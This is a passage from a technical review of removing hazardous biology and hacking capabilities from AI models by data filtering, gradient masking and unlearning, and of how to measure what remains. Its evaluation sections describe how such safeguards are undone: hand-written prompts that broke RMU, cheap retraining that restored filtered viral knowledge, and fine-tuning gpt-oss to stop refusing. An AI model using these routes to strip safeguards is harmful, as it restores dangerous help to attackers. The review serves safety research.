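The weak filter discarded only the articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology. It removed no article labelled as medicine, so by those labels the margin in data was zero. The model still became worse at the adjacent subjects, so the behavioural margin was wider than the margin in data. This probably happened because medical articles use some biology without explaining it.

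Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia text, but some represented biology further from adjacent subjects than others did. They then used RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, to make the models unlearn biology. The models with the greatest separation did not clearly keep more of their knowledge of the adjacent subjects.

### Selective Gradient Masking

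Shilov and colleagues were mainly testing Selective Gradient Masking, their method of reserving some weights for hazardous knowledge and setting them to zero after training. It discards no text at all. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developers choose the reserved weights. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, these belonged to one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and to 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token separately.
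2. They sort the training text into hazardous, harmless and unlabelled groups. All the biology articles went into the hazardous group, a random tenth of the rest into the harmless group, and everything else into the unlabelled group.
3. On hazardous text, the whole network makes its prediction and training computes a gradient for every weight, which determines how that weight should change. The method then sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn.
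4. On harmless text, the method sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction. The rest of the network has to learn to work without them.
5. On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

The method is a variant of gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced. The earlier version blocked gradients at the activations, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some hazardous text change weights outside the reserved area.

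Hazardous documents that a classifier misses end up in the unlabelled group. With ordinary filtering, the model would learn from them in full. Under Selective Gradient Masking, most of what it learns from them still goes into the reserved weights. Those weights already specialise in the topic, so they receive much of the correction when the model makes a mistake on it. Researchers call this absorption. If a harmless document is wrongly labelled as hazardous, only the reserved weights learn from it, so the model loses what it learned from that document when the developers delete those weights.

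To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the capability to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, in the unlabelled group. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With a filter, it would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish is an easy target because many of its words never appear in English. Virology and medicine share far more vocabulary, so leakage could be much higher there.

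For the Wikipedia models, Shilov and colleagues converted each result into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same performance with 38% less computing power. Filtering should therefore produce a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else. The strict filter in the table discarded the adjacent subjects as well as biology.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
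|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the same computing power on less text, and so saw more of the general articles.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that their method, Selective Gradient Masking, offers a better trade-off than either filter because it produced a higher loss on biology for any given loss on the adjacent subjects. But that comparison includes models partway through training, and the result is less clear for the finished models. The weak filter gave a 95% penalty on biology and a 7% penalty on the adjacent subjects. Selective Gradient Masking raised the biology penalty by four points and the adjacent penalty by 31. That could be worthwhile if, as Shilov and colleagues argue, large models can learn dangerous skills from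 the few documents a filter misses, but their models were too small to test this. Relearning the biology took about as long after Selective Gradient Masking as after filtering, so resistance to retraining doesn't clearly favor either method.

The method has a clearer advantage when labels are poor. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, it performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. When only half the training data was labelled, the filtered models performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular models performed as well as one that had completed 60%. Some of that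 remaining performance is general command of language, but 60% is still a lot for a subject the model was supposed to lose.

These methods require training a new model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. They compared how often each subnetwork was used for hazardous text and for general text, and copied those used more for hazardous text by the largest margin. They then trained the model to move hazardous knowledge into the copies, and deleted the copies. Some of the knowledge remained in the rest of the model, so they finished with a light round of RMU.

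In one model, Qwen3.5, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. On a broad academic exam, the score fell from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% in the treated one. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than three points on this exam because they compare the treated model with and without the copies. Across the three models they treated for biology, most of the fall in exam scores came from ten biology and health subjects that made up only 15% of the questions.

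### Testing whether entanglement causes collateral loss

Wybitul and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking to test whether entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. They varied only the model, keeping the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed. Earlier studies had varied the data or the algorithm, either of which could have affected the damage in ways other than through entanglement.

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia text. They trained the first in the ordinary way and used Selective Gradient Masking on the other five, either for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training steps or from the start. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, so all six models kept their knowledge of biology.

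Wybitul and colleagues then measured how far apart the subjects lay inside each model. They averaged the final layer's activations over each passage in a sample of test passages and compared the resulting sets of points with three standard statistics. All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of masked training rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Biology's separation from medicine, chemistry and the environment grew only about two-thirds as much as its separation from general subjects. Those adjacent subjects also moved slightly away from the general ones, although the training had treated both groups alike. They suspect that absorption is the cause, since medical articles contain unlabelled biology.

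Wybitul and colleagues next unlearned biology from every model with three methods: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology directly while continuing to train on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set and rewards the model for moving its weights far from their original values. They ran four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting, and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. None of the methods trained on the adjacent subjects, so nothing directly protected those subjects.

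| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects, most entangled model against least entangled | Damage to adjacent subjects, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | slightly more, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear difference |

Weighted gradient ascent provides the best evidence, because grouping the models by damage gave the same two groups as grouping them by separation. The result for weight divergence regularisation would not be convincing by itself. With RMU, the ratio for retained subjects was as large as with gradient ascent, but the absolute damage was tiny, about a hundredth of that from weight divergence regularisation. One of the more entangled models, with 20% masked training, also did as well under RMU as the disentangled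 ones. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU did too little damage to adjacent subjects to rank the models.

This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral loss, but the experiment changed more than entanglement. Selective Gradient Masking separates the representations of biology and also gathers biology into a small group of weights, and either change could make unlearning cleaner. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have altered other properties of the models. They also trained only one model at each level, so some differences between neighbouring levels may be due to chance. A developer who had trained a model this way would just delete the reserved weights rather than unlearn, so the experiment is useful mainly because it suggests why unlearning does so much damage in ordinary models.

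### When some loss is unavoidable

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, proved a theorem about when an unlearning step, a small change to the weights, must harm knowledge the model should keep. One direction of change raises the loss on the forget set fastest, and another raises the loss on the retain set fastest. If these directions are at right angles, a step can make the model forget without harming what it should keep. If they are nearly the same, any small step that produces enough forgetting also damages the retained knowledge.

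In symbols, let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss, and let $\Delta w$ be the change in the weights. The developer requires the forget loss to rise by at least $Q$ without any rise in the retain loss, using a step no longer than $R$:

$$g_f \cdot \Delta w \ge Q, \qquad g_r \cdot \Delta w \le 0, \qquad \lVert \Delta w \rVert \le R.$$

Provided that a step of length $R$ can achieve $Q$ at all, Chen and colleagues prove that no step meets all three conditions if and only if

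$$\kappa = g_r \cdot g_f \;>\; \kappa_2 = \sqrt{\lVert g_r \rVert^2 \lVert g_f \rVert^2 - \frac{Q^2 \lVert g_r \rVert^2}{R^2}}.$$

The condition is easier to understand in terms of the angle $\theta$ between the two gradients. When $\theta$ is less than 90°, the best step that leaves the retain loss alone runs at right angles to $g_r$, and it raises the forget loss by $R\lVert g_f \rVert \sin\theta$. Damage is therefore unavoidable when

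$$\sin\theta < \frac{Q}{R\,\lVert g_f \rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is the required forgetting as a share of the most that any step of that length could achieve. A developer who requires half of that maximum can't avoid damage when the angle is below 30°. For a tenth of the maximum, the threshold drops to about 6°. Slower unlearning can therefore avoid some damage, but it takes more steps. If the forget and retain sets are identical, the angle is zero and unlearning causes damage at any pace.

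In a test on image classifiers, Chen and colleagues made the forget set progressively more like the retain set. Their estimate of $\kappa$ rose almost exactly in line with this similarity, with correlations of 0.994 and 0.986 for two versions of their algorithm. It also rose during unlearning, as fewer harmless directions remained. Their algorithm stops when $\kappa$ exceeds $\kappa_2$.

The theorem applies to one small step and treats the losses as linear, so it doesn't give the total damage from a full unlearning run. It can also understate the difficulty of the first step. If a model has reached the lowest possible loss on its forget and retain data combined, the gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions and cancel out. The condition for unavoidable damage then can't hold at that step, however entangled the subjects are.

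Because $g_r$ is an average over the whole retain set, a step could make a model worse at medicine and better at history and still meet the condition that the retain loss not rise. To protect medicine, a developer would have to compute a separate gradient from medical text and apply the condition to that.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* contains a related theorem for image generators. Erasing a concept to a given strength does at least a minimum amount of damage to neighbouring concepts, and that minimum rises with the entanglement coefficient. Within each model tested, erasing concepts with higher coefficients caused more collateral damage. More forceful erasure doesn't explain the pattern, because the most entangled concept, "dog", was the least thoroughly erased, scoring 77 against 99 for "cat".

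### Facts that a model can work out again

Even if a developer could remove a fact without damaging anything else, the model might infer it from facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model unlearned that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. It retained the facts that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which make the removed fact a good guess.

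*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the target fact still follows from the remaining facts by a set of logical rules, and "deep" if it doesn't. Deep unlearning requires a developer to remove some harmless facts as well. This is better than weakening the model's general ability to reason, which would make it useless, or blocking one inference, which would probably fail when someone rephrased the question.

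Wang and colleagues try to limit the number of extra facts removed. Their method queries the model and examines its activations to find chains of facts that connect, for example, Ron to Ginny. It discards chains that don't support the target. It then computes a minimum cut, which breaks every remaining chain by removing the set of facts in which the model has the lowest total confidence. These facts form a margin whose width depends on logic rather than similarity of topic. Chains that the search misses stay intact.

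This kind of loss differs from the damage that clumsy methods cause. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish unavoidable ripples, where a model could rebuild the target from harmless fragments, from incidental ones, where a method suppresses two unrelated topics because they often appear together in text. Better algorithms could prevent only the incidental losses, and for a dangerous capability the unavoidable ones could be large. Cultivating a virus, for example, draws on many facts from ordinary textbooks, so blocking every route to that ability might remove much of the model's knowledge of biology.

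*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) argues that some information is very hard to rediscover. A model can't reason its way to an arbitrary fact, such as the result of a particular laboratory measurement, if nothing else it knows implies that fact. Roger puts virology in this group, but a model could probably rediscover known classes of software vulnerability given enough time to think.

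The objection applies more strongly to skills than to isolated facts, because a model can often rebuild a skill from general knowledge and practice. Roger still thinks removal could work for many skills, because they also depend on specific information. For example, writing Python requires knowing its syntax. Roger also doubted that the models of 2024 could reinvent recursion, in which a function calls itself, if they had never seen it.

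Roger concedes that removal can't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. A model that helps students with hacking exercises can help criminals with the same techniques. Removal also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt, or from rediscovering what was removed, which Roger expects to become easier as models improve.

Models reason far better now than when Roger wrote, so the reply is stronger for biology than for hacking. Much of what makes virology dangerous comes from experiments whose results a model can't deduce. Hacking relies heavily on understanding how programs work, which a useful programming assistant must keep. A model with access to a computer can also test its guesses.

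## How to measure the hazard that remains

A pathologist can report on a surgical margin within an hour, but recurrence, the outcome the patient cares about, may take years to appear. A developer who has tried to remove a capability from a model also gets a quick result, a test score, but the outcome that matters is whether someone can later get dangerous help from the model. A quick check is useful only if it predicts the later outcome, and surgeons have measured how often theirs fails to.

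### False alarms and misses at the operating table

Bundles of nerves and blood vessels run along both sides of the prostate. Men who lose them when the prostate is removed are more likely to become impotent or incontinent. In NeuroSAFE, a technique later tested in the NeuroSAFE PROOF trial, the surgeon removes the prostate but at first leaves both bundles in place. A pathologist then freezes the prostate tissue that lay against the bundles, slices it and looks for tumour cells touching the inked edge. If there are any, the surgeon removes some or all of the bundle on that side.

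*Intraoperative assessment and reporting of radical prostatectomy specimens to guide nerve‐sparing surgery* (van der Slot, den Bakker and colleagues, 2020), a Rotterdam study, compared these frozen sections with permanent slices later cut from the same tissue. It covered 491 frozen-section results from 258 men. The permanent slices confirmed 63 of the 74 positive results, a positive predictive value of 85.1%, and 398 of the 417 negative results, a negative predictive value of 95.4%. The negative predictive value is high partly because most edges were clean to begin with. The permanent slices showed tumour at the edge in 82 cases, and the frozen sections had missed 19 of them, nearly one in four.

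The pathologists looked again at those 19 and found every frozen slice clean, so they had not misread them. The tumour appeared only because the laboratory had cut the permanent slices about a quarter of a millimetre deeper. Most of the missed patches were tiny, with a median length of 0.2 mm. The difference in depth also caused nine of the 11 false alarms.

The test was right about the edge of the specimen 85% of the time, but a correct positive result often did not mean that tumour remained in the patient. Surgeons removed extra tissue from the nerve bundle in 54 cases after a correctly read positive section, and in 39 of them (72.2%) that tissue contained no tumour. Van der Slot and colleagues suggest sparing the bundle when the patch of tumour at the edge is no longer than 1 mm, appears in a single slice and is of the least aggressive type. None of the nine such cases had tumour in the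 extra tissue, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as a third.

The frozen sections also covered only part of the gland. In the final report, 89 men had a positive margin, and in 54 of them it lay entirely on surfaces the frozen sections had not covered. A positive margin does not always lead to recurrence. The Rotterdam group cites several studies in which men with up to 3 mm of tumour at the edge stayed free of recurrence for as long as men with clear margins.

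Tests of AI models have similar weaknesses. They sample a small part of what a model knows, and even an accurate score can be a poor measure of what someone could do with the model. Developers can partly make up for this by using harder tests. In the hardest, they retrain the model themselves to see which removed capabilities return.

### Multiple-choice questions

The usual first test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues released in March 2024 together with their unlearning method, RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, covering knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but harmless enough to publish. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes it as a response to earlier hazard tests, which were private and narrow. Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*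 (November 2026) compares its unlearning method with RMU by accuracy on WMDP and on a general academic exam.

A score near 25%, the level of guessing, shows that the model doesn't pick the right answers when asked directly in this format, but the model may still have the knowledge. A model scrambled by RMU, for example, will fail questions whose answers are still in its weights.

High scores can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they built two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them.

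Which safeguard looked better depended on the version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a model until its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the stricter multiple-choice version. Filtering gave lower scores on the version that left the options out of the prompt, where the filtered models did no better than chance. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model had less hazardous knowledge.

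### Open-ended expert tasks

Working out why an experiment failed is much harder than answering a question about virology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of this harder kind, used when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the weights of gpt-oss. For one test, biologists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They described what happens when a step goes wrong, and the model had to find the error. Twelve other experts took the same test so that the model's score could be compared with theirs.

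A low score on such a task is better evidence than a low score on multiple choice, because tricks such as choosing the longest answer don't help. It shows that the model, as tested, can't do the work, but the model may still have the knowledge. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

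The cybersecurity results were ambiguous for another reason. In simulated computer networks, every model that Wallace and colleagues tested scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the failures they saw came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, so the zeros don't show that the models lacked hacking knowledge. A model with the same knowledge but without those weaknesses might have succeeded.

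### Stronger prompting

Some people will put more effort into getting an answer from a model than a benchmark test involves. O'Brien and colleagues imitated them by putting 16 solved examples in the prompt or by having a program search for text that raised the model's score. Filtering held up better than circuit breaking against the program, on average, but worse against the solved examples.

A score from a single attempt can greatly understate the hazard when an attacker can try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They note that someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

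A model that withstands these tests has only withstood the particular prompts that the testers tried. RMU resisted many automated attacks before people broke it with prompts they had written by hand, according to Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

Prompts can also supply the missing knowledge. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, since filtering removes facts but not reading ability. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed. O'Brien's group points out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the filtered models' weakness may add little danger. That is less reassuring when the hard part is combining many passages.

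### Retraining on other facts

A developer of an open-weight model needs to know what retraining brings back. Retraining on the removed facts can teach them again, so their return doesn't show that they were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the facts in the test, so correct answers would mean that the unlearning had only hidden them.

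They also defined removal exactly. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who studied the unlearned weights would then have no way to tell which year was right. Researchers can't compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts instead. High accuracy proves that the information is still there, while low accuracy only suggests that it has gone.

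They tested three methods on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights: gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, RMU, and training on false answers. In each case they chose a setting that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the material it should keep. They retrained on 628 facts, tested on 157 others and reported a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

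The recovery rate was above 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training. Even when the researchers applied the unlearning method RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the held-out dates could still be recovered.

The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge returned because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have recovered about four-fifths of its original accuracy above chance. That is still most of the knowledge, so the conclusion doesn't change.

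The exception was a test in which Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays in a short round of extra training, then made it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that extra training leaves only a shallow trace, which is easy to erase. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts for convenience, so the methods may appear to work better in those tests than they would on real hazardous knowledge.

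The test could miss remaining knowledge if a removal method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces.

Low recovery after retraining can also mean that unlearning damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports retraining tests on 11 treated versions of a similar Llama model. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP after modest retraining. Some others regained very little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour. A retraining test can therefore make a ruined model look secure unless the model's general ability is scored too.

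### Models with the same answers and different weights

Unlearning research has often aimed for a model that answers as if it had never seen the hazardous material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reaching that aim would be enough. The researchers trained a small model on English and Korean and a second one, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

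When Lee and colleagues retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle did. The same happened in a second experiment, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. A new model that started from random weights and also learned to copy the oracle's outputs relearned about as slowly as the oracle. All three models had nearly the same outputs before retraining, so no test of those outputs could have revealed the difference.

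This is strong evidence that testing a model's answers alone can't show that a capability is gone. The models were small, with 100 million weights in the language experiment. But a larger model has more capacity to retain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, so there is little reason to expect a better result at scale.

The experiment also suggested a remedy, distillation, in which a new model learns by copying the outputs of an existing one. Companies often use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first unlearned a capability by ordinary means and then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The new model learned to behave like the unlearned one without picking up its hidden knowledge. In some cases it relearned the capability almost as slowly as a model never trained on the data.

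Distilling into an entirely new model costs about as much as training one, so Lee's group also tried damaging the old model and repairing it. The starting weights were

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. With $\alpha$ at zero nothing changes, and with both settings at one the model starts from scratch. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, for 60–80% of the computing cost, and needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

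Results were less impressive on a real model, the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. The method slowed relearning of the WMDP material but lowered the general exam score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair, since they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model. That is plausible, but nobody will know until a developer with the full training data tries the method.

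### How much retraining a filter withstands

Relearning tests also show that filtering lasts much longer than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, then retrained them on papers about hazardous biology. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning after up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens, found their models ten times as resistant to retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

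When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on harmless encyclopaedia articles, their scores on hazardous biology also did not rise, but models protected by circuit breaking quickly lost their protection. Companies routinely adapt open models to their own data, so they could unintentionally restore a hazard that circuit breaking had suppressed.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of the same retraining from the computing time that O'Brien's group had reported. It put a single run at about $50 and reversing the filter at under $100. O'Brien's co-author Stephen Casper therefore went too far when he said, in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

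*Deep Ignorance* is more cautious than the announcement. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be data. WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The $100 estimate assumes that an attacker already has suitable data, so for a language model the price of computing is only a lower limit on the cost of an attack.

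The data for protein models are mostly public. A protein language model learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and scientists use it to predict the effects of mutations. In their October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all known proteins and others on all but viral proteins. Filtering worsened predictions about viral proteins and left predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. The effect on viral proteins was larger in larger models, which is encouraging. As the models grew, a filtered one gained only about 36% as much skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations as an unfiltered one, but 99% as much for other proteins.

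The averages hide large differences between viruses. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77% of the worsening in basic sequence prediction. The ability to predict mutations hardly changed for the family that includes influenza, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from this filter, despite a good average score.

Retraining on the withheld viral proteins then brought the filtered models level with the unfiltered ones. The table gives the computing this took in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations each). Maiwald and colleagues convert computing into dollars at $4 per hour on an H100, a chip widely used for AI.

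| Weights in the model | Computing for full recovery | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

At every model size, recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half of one per cent of the 315 billion used in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the training needed for recovery could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but their figures are weak evidence for this. From 150 million to 650 million weights, the training needed grew by a factor of 9 to 16. The next increase in model size was about as large, but the training needed grew only by a factor of 3 to 6. They also trained only one model per size and filter, so some of this pattern may be chance.

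These figures are upper limits, because there may be easier ways to recover the ability. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a simple statistical model fitted to a filtered model's activations could pick up some hazardous signals without any retraining. But making a virus takes much more than predicting how a viral protein behaves, and no benchmark yet connects the two. The study therefore shows that this kind of filter is easy to undo, but not how much danger returns.

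### Worst-case training of gpt-oss

Academic groups usually test with small budgets. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, and used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with other models. In biology, it beat OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, by one point on one internal test and trailed it on the rest. It was generally the best open-weight model on those tests, though usually by a small margin. The extra training hardly changed its performance in hacking. OpenAI counted these results in favour of releasing the weights.

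Comparing an open model with its rivals shows how much its release adds to what is already available, but not whether the total is safe. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each adding a little, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. They also didn't give the rival models the extra training they gave gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

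The study provides less evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount from several other biology sources, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving. The halving therefore seems to have removed little capability, though the comparison is poorly controlled because the two models were built separately. Wallace and colleagues also list as a limitation that they never retrained gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed. Their results show what a well-funded attacker could draw out of the model as it stood, but not how much the filtered documents would have added.

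### Reporting a curve instead of a score

Most reports on capability removal lead with a single figure. For example, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, summarises its results as a 33% cut in accuracy on a hazard test, relative to random guessing. That figure describes the model before anyone has tried to retrain it. A better report would plot recovered capability against the amount of retraining, with the usual benchmark score as the first point on the curve.

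The curve needs two others beside it, one for the original model with nothing removed and one for a model that never saw the hazardous data. All three should receive the same retraining. Let $A_{\text{treated}}(c)$, $A_{\text{original}}(c)$ and $A_{\text{never}}(c)$ be their scores after retraining that costs $c$. The share of the original advantage still present in the treated model is

$$r(c) = \frac{A_{\text{treated}}(c) - A_{\text{never}}(c)}{A_{\text{original}}(c) - A_{\text{never}}(c)}.$$

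If $r$ is zero, the treated model learns the material no faster than a model that never learned it, and the removal is as complete as the test can show. If $r$ is one, the treatment has made no difference at that amount of retraining. Once retraining has taught all three models all of the material, both differences are zero and the ratio is meaningless.

The ratio $r$ measures removal, not the hazard that remains. A perfectly filtered model is itself a model that never saw the data, so its $r$ is zero at every cost, even if $79 of computing would teach it everything. A report should therefore give the treated model's actual score at each cost as well as the ratio.

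The protein study shows why every model needs the same retraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further, using only data about non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered model closed only about a fifth of the gap with that improved version.

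Some further details would keep the curve honest:

- Questions that the retraining material doesn't answer show whether hidden knowledge has come back, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Retraining on the removed material itself shows what it costs to teach the capability again. Developers need both results, and should label them separately.
- At each cost, the curve should show the highest score from any retraining method the testers tried. Lee and colleagues did this across several learning rates, since a real attacker would also keep the best result.
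- The cost should include the amount and source of the data as well as the price of computing. For hazardous biology the data may be the larger expense.
- A score for general ability belongs on the same chart, so that readers can tell a secure model from a broken one.

How much accuracy a model regains in retraining depends on how low its accuracy was beforehand. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares unlearning methods at settings where their accuracy before retraining is nearly equal, and reports both the gain and the final held-out accuracy.

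Training a model from scratch without the data is expensive, but developers could do it at small sizes and check whether the pattern holds as the models grow. A cheaper but rougher substitute is to retrain the treated model on the removed facts and on facts of the same kind that could not have been in its training data, such as results published after that data ended. If it learns the removed facts much faster than the new ones, it probably still had them.

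Surgeons wait years to count recurrences, whereas a developer can run a relearning test before releasing a model. But the test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, at the prices of the time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering biological models slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and that AI systems can now help people undo such safeguards. Retraining takes skill as well as money, and as it comes to require less of either, old test results will make a released model look safer than it is.

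## How awake brain mapping finds what must be spared

Testing for leftover tumour, or for a leftover capability, covers only half the problem. Before cutting, a surgeon also has to know which surrounding tissue the patient cannot do without.

Brain surgeons find the areas they must spare mainly through direct electrical stimulation. The surgeon touches the exposed brain with a probe that delivers a weak current. In a language area, the current disrupts the nerve cells for a few seconds, and the patient, who is awake, stops talking or can't name a picture. In an area that controls movement, it makes a muscle twitch. Surgeons call a spot where stimulation has any of these effects a positive site and spare it. A spot where it has no effect is a negative site, which they may remove.

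### Why anatomy and scans are not enough

Textbooks place the production of speech in Broca's area, a patch of the frontal lobe that is on the left in most people. Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger (2008), in *Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection*, mapped language in 250 patients and found many sites well outside it. They divided the brain's surface into one-centimetre squares and counted how often stimulating each one interrupted language. Stimulation stopped speech only about 30% of the time even in the frontal square where it did so most often. A surgeon who spared that square in every patient would usually spare tissue the patient didn't need for speech, and would still miss sites elsewhere. Working tissue can also lie inside a tumour, so surgeons can't safely assume that everything within its borders can be removed.

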